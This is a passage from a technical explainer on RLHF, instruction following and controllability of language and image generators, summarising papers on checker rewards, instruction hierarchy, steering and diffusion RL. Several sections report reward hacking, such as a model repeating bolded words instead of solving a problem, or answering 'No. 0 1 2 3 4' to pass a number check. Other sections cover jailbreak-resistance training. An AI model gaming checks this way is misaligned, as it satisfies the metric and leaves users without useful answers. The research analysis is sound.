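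To test whether preference training could do as well with the same information, Pyatkin and colleagues had five models answer each prompt and used the checkers to build 31,751 comparisons, each between an answer that met every constraint and one that broke at least one. Starting from the preference-trained model, DPO on these comparisons reached 79.7 on IFEval, no better than before, while GRPO on the same prompts reached 89.7. They point out that the five models tended to succeed on the same easy prompts and fail on the same hard ones, so hard prompts seldom produced a usable pair. GRPO doesn't need such pairs, because a checker can score any attempt. On IFBench, DPO scored 29.3 and GRPO 30.6, so in this experiment most of GRPO's advantage was on constraints like those it had practised.

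Code can't check some things a user might ask for, such as a friendly tone. *VerIF* (2025) combined code checks with an AI judge and then removed each in turn. Without the code checks, the IFEval score fell from 84.5 to 76.2, but the score on CFBench, a broader test, barely changed. Without the judge, the IFEval score fell to 74.7 and the CFBench score fell from 72 to 59.

Checker rewards can also train a model to satisfy the checks while ignoring the question. One of Pyatkin and colleagues' models received a school problem about how far a flower shop should cut its prices. The prompt also asked for at least 972 words, several highlighted sections and a few required words, including "shoulder" and "interview". The model repeated the required words in bold many times and never solved the problem. This is over-optimisation, and a checker reward does not penalise it.

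Some of the strongest open models do something similar. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), Yoon, Seo and colleagues took a question that DeepSeek V4 Pro had answered well, averaging 9.33 out of 10 from three AI judges, and added the constraint that the answer contain exactly five numbers. The model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passes the check but got 2.00 from the judges. Across frontier models, those that satisfied the most constraints tended to give the worst answers. Yoon and colleagues connect this pattern with reinforcement learning for instruction following, and cite the technical reports of DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, the model in second place on the December leaderboard. Since Artificial Analysis counts only whether the constraints were met, a high IFBench score is weak evidence that a user will get a useful answer.

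### Balancing obedience against quality

Yoon and colleagues explain the failure with Bayes' rule. Call the request x, the constraints c and the answer y. Then

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | y, x) · p(y | x)

The first factor on the right is the probability that the answer meets the constraints, which the checker measures. The second is the probability of the answer given the request without the constraints. The answer "No. 0 1 2 3 4," scores perfectly on the first factor and very poorly on the second, but a checker reward leaves out the second.

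The KL penalty ought to help here, so Yoon and colleagues strengthened it on Qwen3-1.7B, which in this report's notation means cutting β from 1,000 to 20. This returned quality to its starting level of 3.98 but removed almost all the benefit of training, since the model satisfied 23.0% of constraints, against 22.2% before training.

Pyatkin and colleagues added a preference reward to the checker reward. An answer that passed the checker gained a point if a reward model scored it above 7 and lost half a point if not. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score was 30, much closer to the preference-trained model's 25.5 than to the 44.6 from checker rewards alone.

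Yoon and colleagues' own method, CALIF, needs no reward model or judge. It works as follows.

1. Before training, the original model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without them.
2. The original model then computes how probable each of the two answers is, given the request alone, as an average log-probability per token. The constrained answer sets a lower limit, ℓ₀, and the unconstrained one an upper limit, ℓ₁.
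3. During GRPO training, the policy writes eight answers per prompt. A checker gives each one a reward between 0 and 1, the share of constraints it meets.
4. The original model computes the same average, ℓ, for each new answer. If ℓ lies between the two limits and the answer meets at least one constraint, it earns a bonus of 0.1. If ℓ is below ℓ₀, it keeps the checker reward without the bonus. If ℓ is above ℓ₁, its reward is zero.

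When the researchers rewarded probability without an upper limit, the model's answers became repetitive, because repetitive text is very probable. The average answer grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

They trained five model set-ups, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on 95,373 prompts, and used GPT-5.6 Sol to grade quality from 1 to 10. These are the averages on IFBench:

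| | Constraints satisfied (%) | Answer quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.0 | 4.51 |
| Checker reward only | 44.9 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6 | 4.59 |

CALIF keeps a bit under half of the gain in obedience and loses no quality. It also carries over better to instructions that code can't check. On three benchmarks graded against rubrics, it beat the untrained models on 40 of 45 measures, while the checker reward alone did so on 14. Adding an AI judge to the reward usually produced higher quality than CALIF but satisfied fewer constraints. Every variant gave up some of one aim to get more of the other, and the developer set that tradeoff before anyone used the model.

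### Letting the user set the balance

*One Model for All* (2026) objects that ordinary RLHF commits a model to a single average preference that the developer chose. A more controllable model would change its behaviour when a user gives more weight to a quality such as brevity or caution.

The usual starting point is a separate reward model for each trait. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes the typical way to combine them, a weighted sum

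r_w(y) = w₁·r₁(y) + w₂·r₂(y) + … + w_K·r_K(y)

in which the weights are not negative and add up to one. The ideal policy for a given set of weights is then the one from the previous section with r_w as its reward, so it is proportional to π_base(y)·exp(β·r_w(y)).

A developer could train one policy for each set of weights, but the number of training runs grows quickly. Training one policy per trait and blending them afterwards takes fewer runs. The ideal policy for trait k, π_k, is proportional to π_base·exp(β·r_k). The product of these policies, each raised to the power w_k, is proportional to the ideal policy for the weights w, because the powers of π_base add up to one and the weighted rewards add up to r_w. This blend needs no further training. In practice, developers blend next-token probabilities or average the models' parameters, and both methods only approximate the product.

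The remaining option is a single policy that takes the weights as an extra input. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) gives the standard method, which maximises the average reward over many weightings and scores each answer with the weights that came with its prompt. The user can then adjust the weights like sliders.

Weighted sums have a blind spot of their own. Suppose the nurse's assistant can write a short reply with the dose alone, a full reply that adds interactions and monitoring, or a middling one with the dose and the main warning, and that two reward models score them like this:

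| Reply | Thoroughness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 2 |
| Middling | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Full | 2 | 0 |

No other reply beats the middling one on both traits, and many nurses would choose it. But under every weighting it scores 0.8, while the better of the short and full replies scores at least 1, so strong training on a weighted sum will never converge on it. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) addresses the general form of this problem by changing the weights during training, and reports better trade-offs in fewer steps than with fixed weights.

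### The price of one fixed weighting

Most developers still train with one weighting. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, University of Toronto economist Gans (2026) examines when that is a good idea. He asks more generally whether to build preferences into a system during training or apply them afterwards to its output, and he treats RLHF as an example of the first approach.

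If the reward matches what people want, and what they want doesn't change, RLHF can only help. Any measure that rises with the reward will then rise or stay the same.

Gans models what happens when a user's aims differ from those used in training. He fixes a prompt with a finite list of possible answers, each scored on several criteria, and trains the policy on one set of weights for those criteria. As β grows, the policy puts nearly all its probability on the best answer under those weights, so a user whose weights favour a different answer hardly ever sees that answer. Gans compares this with an idealised system that leaves the base model alone, learns what the user wants and picks the best answer from the full list. For large enough β, the idealised system serves this user better, and Gans calls the difference a capability tax.

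The nurse's three replies show how much a user can lose when her priorities differ from the developer's. Suppose the base model writes each reply a third of the time, and the developer puts a weight of 0.75 on thoroughness and 0.25 on brevity. At β = 2, the trained model writes the full reply 72% of the time, the middling one 18% and the short one 10%, which raises its average score by the developer's weights from 0.93 to 1.28. For a nurse in a hurry, with the two weights swapped, the average falls from 0.93 to 0.65, so she would have been better off with the untrained model. If the untrained model wrote four replies and software picked the best by her weights, she would average 1.36 out of a possible 1.5.

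Generating those four replies takes four times as much computing as generating one, and Gans accepts that building the preference into the model can be the better choice when there isn't enough time or money to generate several candidates. If the preference must be built in and aims may change, he recommends a smaller β.

A larger gap in the argument is that the theorem holds the prompt fixed. A nurse who types "just the dose, please" has changed the prompt, and if the labelers rewarded replies that followed such requests, the trained model will probably give her the short reply more readily than the base model would. So the loss mainly affects wishes that users don't state or can't put into words.

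### Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's

Weights are unsuitable when one party has authority over the other. If the hospital's standing instructions forbid the assistant to give doses for children, that rule should override a nurse's request for one. Researchers call the required ordering an instruction hierarchy. As *IH-Benchmark* (2026) explains, instruction following concerns whether a model satisfies an instruction, and the hierarchy concerns which instruction prevails when two conflict. In the simplest version, the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, outranks the user's prompt.

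*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train models to follow the system prompt over the user prompt when the two conflict. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote half of the user prompts to conflict with the system prompt. The model being trained has to reason about how the two prompts relate before it answers, and it should refuse the conflicting part of a request while still helping with the rest. The other half of the user prompts contain no conflict, so a model that learned to refuse whenever it saw a system prompt would do badly on them.

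*HIPO* (2026) uses two reward functions, one for obeying the system prompt and one for being useful to the user. Training maximises usefulness while requiring obedience to meet a threshold. The weight on obedience adjusts automatically during training, so the developer doesn't have to guess it in advance.

Which conflicts a model trains on also matters. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, noticed that the training sets released by OpenAI and NVIDIA contained no cases in which the developer and the user want entirely different tasks, such as when a system prompt says to answer questions about drug leaflets and the user wants a cover letter. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B on such cases made them better at following the instruction hierarchy on a wide range of realistic tasks that they hadn't trained on.

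*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Alibaba, tested how much training adds to giving a model a written safety policy. Users tried to get models to break the policy, either by asking directly or with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The paper compared a model without the policy, the same model with the policy in its system prompt, and a model trained by GRPO with a reward model that could see the policy. It also tested its own method, in which one copy of the model sees the policy and a second copy, which doesn't, learns to match the first copy's next-token probabilities. The table gives the rate of unsafe answers, averaged over four tests, and the score on XSTest, which checks that a model still answers harmless questions that only sound dangerous.

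| | Qwen2.5-7B: unsafe (%) | Qwen2.5-7B: XSTest | Qwen2.5-14B: unsafe (%) | Qwen2.5-14B: XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 31.5 | 94.4 | 23.9 | 96.4 |
| Policy in the prompt | 19.3 | 85.2 | 7.5 | 82.4 |
| GRPO with a policy reward | 7.5 | 82.0 | 3.5 | 86.2 |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0 | 88.8 | 3.0 | 90.4 |

Reinforcement learning reduced unsafe answers well below the level the prompt achieved in both models, although the prompt worked much better in the larger model than in the smaller one. Every method made the models somewhat more likely to refuse harmless questions. These results are averages over fixed sets of test prompts. The section on guarantees covers what a determined attacker could still extract.

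### Prompting, steering and training

Developers can also control a model by changing its activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer as the model processes text. In activation steering, a researcher collects activations from prompts that bring out a trait and from prompts that bring out its opposite, then subtracts the second set from the first to get a direction. Adding a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model writes pushes the output towards the trait, without any training or change to the prompt.

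Prompting usually gives better control than steering, although steering could in theory be more precise because the multiple of the direction can take any value. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared the two methods on personality, sentiment and features of language, at three levels of detail. Prompting did better overall, and adding a few examples improved it further. Steering matched or beat prompting only at the coarsest level and fell further behind as the requested behaviour became more specific. Even a steering method that trained its direction on data did worse than prompting overall.

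Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) offer an explanation in *Steer Like the LLM*. They treated a prompt as a form of steering and measured how much it shifted the activations at each token. A good prompt shifts the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, a pattern that popular steering methods don't reproduce. When they trained small models to imitate this pattern, steering improved and compared well with prompting on two of their benchmarks.

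Comparisons that add training as a third option are harder to interpret. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compares prompting, steering and fine-tuning on 50 behaviours, with 1,000 test prompts for each. However, it used Llama 3.1 8B for steering and fine-tuning but GPT-4 as the strong baseline for prompting, so a difference between methods may be a difference between models. Wu and colleagues' table compares training with prompting more cleanly, although it covers only safety rules.

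RLHF also makes prompting more effective. A prompt can control a model only if the model follows instructions, and feedback training improves that ability, as it did for InstructGPT. If prompting beats steering on a model trained with feedback, the training is partly responsible.

### How much of the range can a prompt reach?

The benchmarks so far mostly test whether a model obeyed a particular instruction. Cheng and colleagues' *GenCtrl*, which drew the distinction between reachable and controllable outputs, examines which outputs a user could get at all.

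Cheng and colleagues consider a conversation that opens in state x₀ and measure a property y of the model's reply, such as its formality on a scale from 0 to 1. The reachable set R(x₀, U, t) contains every value of y that some sequence of user inputs from the set U can produce by turn t. Strict controllability requires every opening to work, which is very demanding, so they relax it to the α-controllable set, which contains the values that at least a share 1 − α of openings can reach. With α = 0.1, a value counts if at least nine openings in ten can reach it. For continuous measurements, they divide the scale into N bins and ignore any bin that inputs hit with a probability below p.

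Nobody can try every prompt, so they sample. If a bin has a probability of at least p, then m random inputs will all miss it with a probability of at most (1 − p)^m. Over N bins, the chance of missing any of them is at most N·(1 − p)^m. Setting this equal to a tolerated error δ gives the number of inputs needed:

m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

(m must also be at least N). With ten bins, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, that comes to 104 inputs. The procedure then repeats this for k random openings and keeps only the values reached from all of them. Ignoring errors in the individual estimates, a value that can be reached from fewer than nine openings in ten has less than a 0.3% chance of being reached from all 57 openings. The method doesn't use the model's internals, so it works for any generator, but the guarantee covers only the prompts, openings and measurement that the researcher chose.

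They asked three small models for stories at formality levels drawn evenly from 0 to 1, and a separate neural network scored the results. After each miss, the user told the model its score and whether the story was too formal or too informal. Without examples, none of the models covered the whole range within five turns. With five examples in the first prompt, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did so by the fifth turn, and Qwen3-4B had a median control error of 0.09. SmolLM3-3B still didn't cover the range.

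When asked for a formality of 25.65%, Qwen3-4B first wrote a line that scored 12.27%, then corrected itself to 25.24%. When asked for 96.31%, it wrote a line that scored 99.72%. After being told four times that this was too formal, it was still scoring above 99.6% and had done little more than swap "at once" for "immediately" and back again.

Among Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, coverage kept growing with size, but control error fell mostly among the smaller models. Without examples, the 14-billion model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average. Picking a level at random would give an average error of 0.33.

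Success on one task is also a poor guide to success on another. Qwen3-4B, the best at formality, made no mistakes when asked for odd or even numbers. But when asked for a sentence with a certain average word length, it was reliable over only 7% of the range and tended to fall back on stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat". Gemma3-4B was reliable over 61% of the range on that task.

These results don't measure the effect of RLHF, because Cheng and colleagues prompted finished models, which had already been through instruction training, and didn't compare them with earlier versions. A finished model could be hard to control because feedback training failed to provide control, because the training weakened it, or because the model was too small to be controlled well under any training. Distinguishing these explanations would require running the same procedure on one model before and after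 its feedback training, as Pyatkin and colleagues did with IFEval and IFBench scores.

The researchers also tried image generators, again through prompts alone. They asked for between 0 and 20 objects on a white background, across 80 kinds of object, and counted the results with an object detector. The best model, FLUX-s, had a median error of 3.52 objects, where random guessing would be off by about 7. It did reliably produce more objects when asked for more. Placing an object in a given corner was harder still, because the models tended to put everything in the centre. FLUX-s and another generator, SDXL, could produce every level of colour saturation from 0 to 100%, but the level they produced had almost no connection with the level requested.

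## How does it work for image and video generators?

Cheng and colleagues found that image generators are bad at counting when given only a prompt. Reinforcement learning can fix much of this. In one experiment, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image model, was trained with a reward from software that counted the objects in its pictures. It drew the requested number 50% of the time before training and 95% afterwards. Rewards learned from people's choices lead to pictures that people like better, but they can make a model worse at drawing what the prompt describes.

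### From noise to a picture

Most image generators today are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow-matching models. Both begin with random noise and clean it up over many small steps until a picture appears. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, describe how a flow-matching model learns to do this. Training takes a real picture x₀ and some random noise x₁, and blends them in a proportion set by t, a number between 0 and 1:

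x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁

The network sees the blend and the prompt, and learns to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀, which points from the picture towards the noise. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise at t = 1 and moves against the predicted velocity until it reaches t = 0. Suppose one of the numbers that make up the picture starts at −0.4 and should end at 0.8. Its velocity is −1.2, so each of 40 equal steps adds 0.03 to it. (In practice the prediction shifts a little as the picture takes shape.)

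Reward is harder to apply to this process than to text. A language model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, and both PPO and DPO use that number. Nobody can compute this probability for an image generator, because too many paths through the noise could end at the same picture to add them all up. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason RLHF methods for text don't carry over directly.

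The reward also comes late. Xu and colleagues took a generator that works in 40 steps and, at each step, scored the finished picture it predicted. Every score was low until about step 15, and good pictures stood out clearly from bad ones only after about step 30. According to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), this makes it hard to tell which steps led to a good result. Flow-matching models pose another problem because every later step is fixed once the starting noise is chosen, whereas reinforcement learning needs to try alternatives and compare them.

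### Who compared the pictures

Developers train reward models for pictures, often called scorers, on human comparisons, as they do for text. A scorer looks at a picture and its prompt. These are some of the best known:

| Scorer | Who chose | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward (2023) | Trained annotators from a data company | 136,892 |
| PickScore (2023) | 4,375 users of a web app | 583,747 |
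| HPS v2 (2023) | 50 contractors, with 7 people checking their work | 798,090 |
| HPSv3 (2025) | 9 to 19 annotators per pair, plus users of Midjourney | 1.17 million |

ImageReward's annotators rated pictures on how well they matched the prompt, how faithful they looked and whether they were harmless, then ranked four to nine pictures for each prompt. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected PickScore's data from people who wanted pictures for themselves. A user typed a prompt, saw two pictures and picked one or called a tie. The app then replaced the rejected picture with a new one, and the user chose again.

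The first HPS used 25,000 choices by users of the chat service Discord. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) compared pictures from nine generators and real photographs. It also used ChatGPT to rewrite many of the prompts, because users of image generators often add style words to their requests. In the collection it drew on, 28.5% of prompts contained "artstation", the name of an art website, and about 15% named the same artist.

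*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) added 57,759 high-quality photographs to the comparisons. A scorer trained mostly on generated pictures learns little about how much better a good photograph can look.

The scorers also differ in how they process a picture. PickScore converts the prompt and the picture separately into lists of numbers and measures how well the two lists match. ImageReward combines features of the prompt and the picture before it computes a score. HPSv3 builds on a model that can answer questions about pictures, and it predicts a range for each score to allow for inconsistent labels.

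None of these reward models predicts people's choices very accurately, partly because people disagree. ImageReward matched 65% of choices, about the rate at which two of its annotators agreed with each other. PickScore got 70.5%, compared with 68.0% for human experts, who were friends and colleagues of the researchers. The experts were at a disadvantage because they didn't know what the user had in mind when typing the prompt. Random guessing would get 56.8% on the same test, since a tie could earn half a point.

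Agreement also depends on how different the pictures are. Wu, Hao and colleagues' labelers agreed 93% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 65% when comparing it with Stable Diffusion 1.4. As generators improve, more comparisons will probably be this close, and labelers' choices will be a less reliable guide to which picture is better. Ma and colleagues dealt with disagreement by training only on pairs where annotators' choices were nearly unanimous. This makes the labels cleaner but drops the pairs on which tastes differ. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) instead fits a separate scorer to each of 631 Pick-a-Pic users.

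The scorers are also not always reliable at measuring how well a picture follows its prompt, which matters for controllability. *DPOK* (2023) found that ImageReward agreed with people on 86% of pairs that tested colour but only 74% of pairs that tested counting. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore sometimes chose the prettier picture over the one that matched the prompt.

### Three ways to train the generator

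An early method retrained the generator on its own pictures, weighting each one by exp(β·r), the same factor by which the ideal policy reweights text. This works poorly because the loss used to train diffusion models only approximates a probability. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) did better by treating each denoising step as an action. At each step the model takes the prompt and the current noisy picture as input, and its action is the slightly cleaner picture that comes next. A diffusion model draws that next picture from a bell curve centred on the network's prediction, so the probability of each step is easy to calculate, even though the probability of the whole picture isn't.

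DDPO, a method from Black and colleagues, generates pictures, scores the finished ones and makes every step that led to a high-scoring picture more likely. Like PPO, it can limit the size of each update. Because DDPO needs only a score, almost anything can serve as the reward. Black and colleagues used the size of the compressed image file, which prompts can't control because captions almost never mention it. They also used a beauty score learned from 176,000 human ratings. To reward pictures that matched the prompt, they had an AI model describe each picture and scored how closely the description resembled the prompt, with no human judging the result.

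**Learning from pairs of pictures.** *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that Diffusion-DPO applies DPO to preferred and rejected pictures at each denoising step. As with text, this needs no reward model. It therefore avoids a drawback of RLHF listed in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), that the generator can exploit flaws in the reward model.

Training adds noise to both pictures and asks the network to remove it. Since each step is a bell curve, a smaller error means a higher probability. Let d(x) be the squared error of the network in training on picture x, minus the error of a frozen copy of the original network. For a winner x_w and a loser x_l, the loss is

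−log σ( c·[d(x_l) − d(x_w)] )

where c is a positive constant. The loss falls as the network gets better than the original at restoring winners and worse at restoring losers.

*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) tested Diffusion-DPO on SDXL, a widely used open generator. On prompts from Pick-a-Pic, the method raised the average ImageReward score from 0.51 to 0.76, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning raised it to 0.58. A separate beauty score stayed at 5.99.

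**Comparing pictures within a group.** In May 2025 two teams brought GRPO to flow-matching models. Liu and colleagues' version works as follows.

1. The generator adds a little fresh noise at every step and adjusts its path to compensate. The range of pictures it produces stays the same, but a given starting point can now lead to different pictures, and each step has a probability.
2. For each prompt, it makes a group of pictures in 10 steps instead of 40, which made training more than four times as fast.
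3. A scorer or a checker rates the finished pictures.
4. GRPO then works as it does for text, with a KL penalty, but it raises or lowers the probability of denoising steps instead of tokens.

For the prompt asking for three white cups, the counting checker scores each picture as 1 minus the counting error divided by the number requested. Three cups score 1, two or four score 0.67, and five score 0.33. In a group of four pictures with two, three, four and five cups, the average is 0.67. Training pushes the model towards the picture with three cups and away from the one with five. The other two have no effect because their scores equal the average.

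Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, trained image and video models in a similar way, with more than 10,000 prompts. They started all the pictures in a group from the same noise, skipped a random 40% of the steps to save computing, and left out the KL penalty. When they compared methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with an HPS scorer as the reward, the score rose from 0.239 to 0.365 with DanceGRPO, 0.357 with ReFL (Xu and colleagues' method), 0.297 with DDPO and 0.241 with a version of DPO. ReFL runs the scorer backwards to find which changes to the picture would raise its score, and passes those changes to the generator. This requires a scorer that responds smoothly to small changes, so ReFL can't use an ordinary object counter as the reward.

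### Counting rewards against taste rewards

Liu and colleagues used the checks from GenEval, a test in which an object detector finds the objects in a picture and checks their number, colour and position. These are the percentages of pictures that passed:

| | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | After Flow-GRPO | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 78 | 99 | 92 |
| Counting | 50 | 95 | 85 |
| Colours | 81 | 92 | 92 |
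| Position | 24 | 99 | 75 |
| Right colour on the right object | 52 | 86 | 61 |
| Overall | 63 | 95 | 84 |

The model put objects in the right place about a quarter of the time before training and almost always afterwards. Overall, it scored 11 points higher than GPT-4o, the best of the other models in the comparison.

The same detector supplied both the training rewards and the test scores, so part of the gain could come from the model learning to make images that the detector scores highly. Results on other tests suggest that most of the gain is real. On a separate benchmark with different objects and relationships, the score for 2D object placement rose from 0.29 to 0.54 and the numeracy score from 0.59 to 0.68, while the texture score fell slightly. The GenEval gain also carried over to 20 kinds of object absent from training, with an overall score of 90%.

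Counting carried over less well. After training on two to four objects, the model drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, a large improvement from 13% but still less than half.

Checker rewards also improved the text inside generated images. Liu and colleagues asked for signs with particular words on them and deducted points for each letter that would have to change. A sign that should read "PHARMACY" but reads "PHARMCY" would earn 0.875, because one of the eight letters is missing. Text accuracy rose from 59% to 92%.

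Preference scorers gave much less consistent results. Xue and colleagues trained two models on an HPS scorer alone and then on HPS together with CLIP, an older model that measures how well a picture matches a caption.

| | HPS score | GenEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.239 | 42.1 |
| … trained on HPS | 0.365 | 52.1 |
| … trained on HPS and CLIP | 0.335 | 52.2 |
| FLUX | 0.304 | 65.9 |
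| … trained on HPS | 0.372 | 56.1 |
| … trained on HPS and CLIP | 0.343 | 68.7 |

Training on preferences alone made the older model about ten points better at matching prompts and FLUX, a newer and stronger model, about ten points worse. One plausible reason is that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made such obvious mistakes that almost any push towards better pictures corrected some of them. FLUX had fewer obvious mistakes left, so there was more to gain from looks. Adding CLIP took FLUX to slightly above its starting point, though the improvement of 2.8 points is small next to the 32 points that a checker reward gave Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. (The comparison is rough, since the models differ.)

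People are still the better judges of some qualities. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uni-Layout* that one page layout can score higher than another on rules about alignment and clutter and still look worse. They had professional annotators with more than five years' experience in graphic design judge 100,000 layouts, then trained an evaluator on those judgments.

### When the score rises and the pictures suffer

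*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* describes visual models as especially prone to over-optimisation, and Liu and colleagues found two forms of it in their experiments. They ran each kind of training with and without the KL penalty, then measured picture quality on a separate set of prompts using two scores, where higher is better.

| Reward | KL penalty | Score on the task | Picture quality (DeQA) | ImageReward |
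|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval checks | No | 95% | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval checks | Yes | 95% | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text on signs | No | 93% | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text on signs | Yes | 92% | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

When trained with a checker reward and no KL penalty, the model drew the right objects but the pictures were ugly, much as language models trained only on checkable constraints wrote compliant but useless answers. Adding the KL penalty prevented nearly all of the damage with almost no loss of accuracy. For text, however, Yoon and colleagues found that a penalty strong enough to protect quality removed most of the gain in compliance.

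In the PickScore rows, quality is high both with and without the KL penalty. But without the penalty, the model settled on one style and produced nearly identical pictures from different starting noise. The quality scores don't reflect this because each is based on a single picture, though someone who asks for four versions of a poster would notice immediately. The KL penalty preserved variety, but training took longer, and Liu and colleagues still saw occasional over-optimisation on some prompts.

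Xue and colleagues found that the KL penalty made little difference and left it out, which seems to contradict this. However, their main tables report scores, not variety. They did see that models trained only on HPS produced pictures with an unnatural, "oily" look, and that adding CLIP kept them more realistic. For video, they found that starting each clip in a group from different noise always led to over-optimisation, so they start them all from the same noise.

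Viewers' tastes may also encourage oversaturated colours. Image generators have a guidance setting that controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture, and very high settings tend to produce harsh, saturated colours. Users in Kirstain and colleagues' data usually preferred pictures made at a setting of 9 to those made at 3. But high settings do worse on FID, a standard measure of how closely a set of generated pictures resembles real ones. A scorer trained on such choices can therefore reward pictures that look less like photographs.

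### A commercial system in 2026

*Wan-Image* (2026) describes how Alibaba's Wan team trained a commercial image generator released in April 2026. The model first went through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, with a filter that removed pictures with faults such as greasy textures. The team then trained it with reinforcement learning.

The team collected preferences with the help of trained aesthetic experts and sorted the data into domains. It kept the prompts separate from those used in supervised fine-tuning, so that the model couldn't earn a high reward by recalling pictures it had memorised. The team also found that a reward model could do well on held-out comparisons from the same dataset and still be a poor guide for training, a problem it calls preference overfitting. To address this, it used a separate benchmark with more varied sources to choose the reward model's design, size,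 training data and loss function.

The team then trained the generator in stages, using different methods to improve different abilities. The methods were DPO, ReFL, DenseGRPO (a newer relative of Flow-GRPO) and ReFMA, an in-house method that follows the reward model's gradients and balances training across noise levels. According to the report, the stages together led to more realistic photographs, fewer structural errors, better text and more attractive pictures.

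Reinforcement learning raised the win score by 15% to 50% over the supervised model, depending on the task. The win score is the share of comparisons a model wins, with half credit when both pictures are good. The increases are relative, so a score of 0.40 would rise to between 0.46 and 0.60. They don't show how much each method contributed because they cover the whole sequence of methods. In human evaluations, the finished model beat GPT Image 1.5 overall but trailed Google's Nano Banana Pro.

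Some of the system's control comes from a language model that rewrites the user's prompt into a detailed description before it reaches the generator. The team also trained this rewriter with GRPO, rewarding it for keeping to the user's intent, writing rich descriptions and using accurate language. These aims can conflict, because a richer description may include things the user never asked for. For ordinary text-to-image requests, the system uses the rewriter only for categories such as posters, diagrams and pictures with a lot of text.

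### Does preferred video obey physics?

Video also has motion, and people can prefer motion that looks right without being able to tell whether it is physically correct. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (Liang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists physical plausibility among the aims of reinforcement learning for video, because ordinary training often fails to produce it.

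Xue and colleagues trained HunyuanVideo, a text-to-video model, with a scorer called VideoAlign, which rates a clip's look and the quality of its motion, including how objects deform. The motion score rose 181%, from 1.37 to 3.85, and the score for looks rose 56%. For a model that animates a still picture, the motion score rose 91%. Human artists also preferred the trained models' clips.

The large increase in the motion score is weak evidence of better physics, because VideoAlign supplied both the score and the reward. The artists' judgments are independent of VideoAlign, but they measure preference rather than physical accuracy. VideoAlign can also rate how well a clip matches its prompt, but Xue and colleagues left those ratings out of the training because they were too unstable, so the reward did not directly train the model to show what the prompt described.

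Preferences probably help with errors that anyone can see. Alibaba's team found that reinforcement learning reduced distorted bodies in still pictures, and viewers of a video would also object if a cup sank through a table. They are less likely to notice a cup that falls at three quarters of the right speed. A cup dropped from rest falls about 1.2 metres in half a second, so a program that tracked the cup could check its fall if it knew the scale of the scene. Liu and colleagues suggest using object detectors and trackers as rewards for physical realism, but they expect video to also need more advanced reward models.

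## What does it guarantee, and what does it not?

Suppose the hospital wants an assurance that its assistant will never state a dose for a child. A useful guarantee would specify the property (the reply contains no children's dose), the prompts it covers, and the highest failure rate that the hospital will accept. With X for the set of prompts, F for the set of forbidden replies and ε for the accepted rate, it would read:

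P(the reply is in F, given prompt x) ≤ ε, for every x in X

A weaker guarantee would limit only the average failure rate over typical prompts. A model could meet a limit of one failure in a thousand and still state a children's dose every time a nurse words the request in a particular way, provided that only one request in a thousand has that wording.

RLHF alone provides neither kind of guarantee. Its objective is the average reward on the training prompts minus the KL penalty. This objective doesn't forbid any reply or set a maximum failure rate, so training can leave a rare failure in place if removing it would lose more reward elsewhere. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory of language models, lists the mathematical bounds of safety guarantees among the field's open problems.

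### Rare replies never quite disappear

The factor exp(β·r), by which the ideal policy multiplies each reply's base probability, is always positive, so a reply that the base model can produce never reaches probability zero. Suppose the base model writes a forbidden reply 1% of the time, its reward is 5 below that of every other reply, and β is 1. Its probability becomes

0.01·e^(−5) / (0.99 + 0.01·e^(−5)) ≈ 0.00007

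which is almost 150 times lower than before. Over 100 million such requests, the assistant will still write the forbidden reply about 6,800 times.

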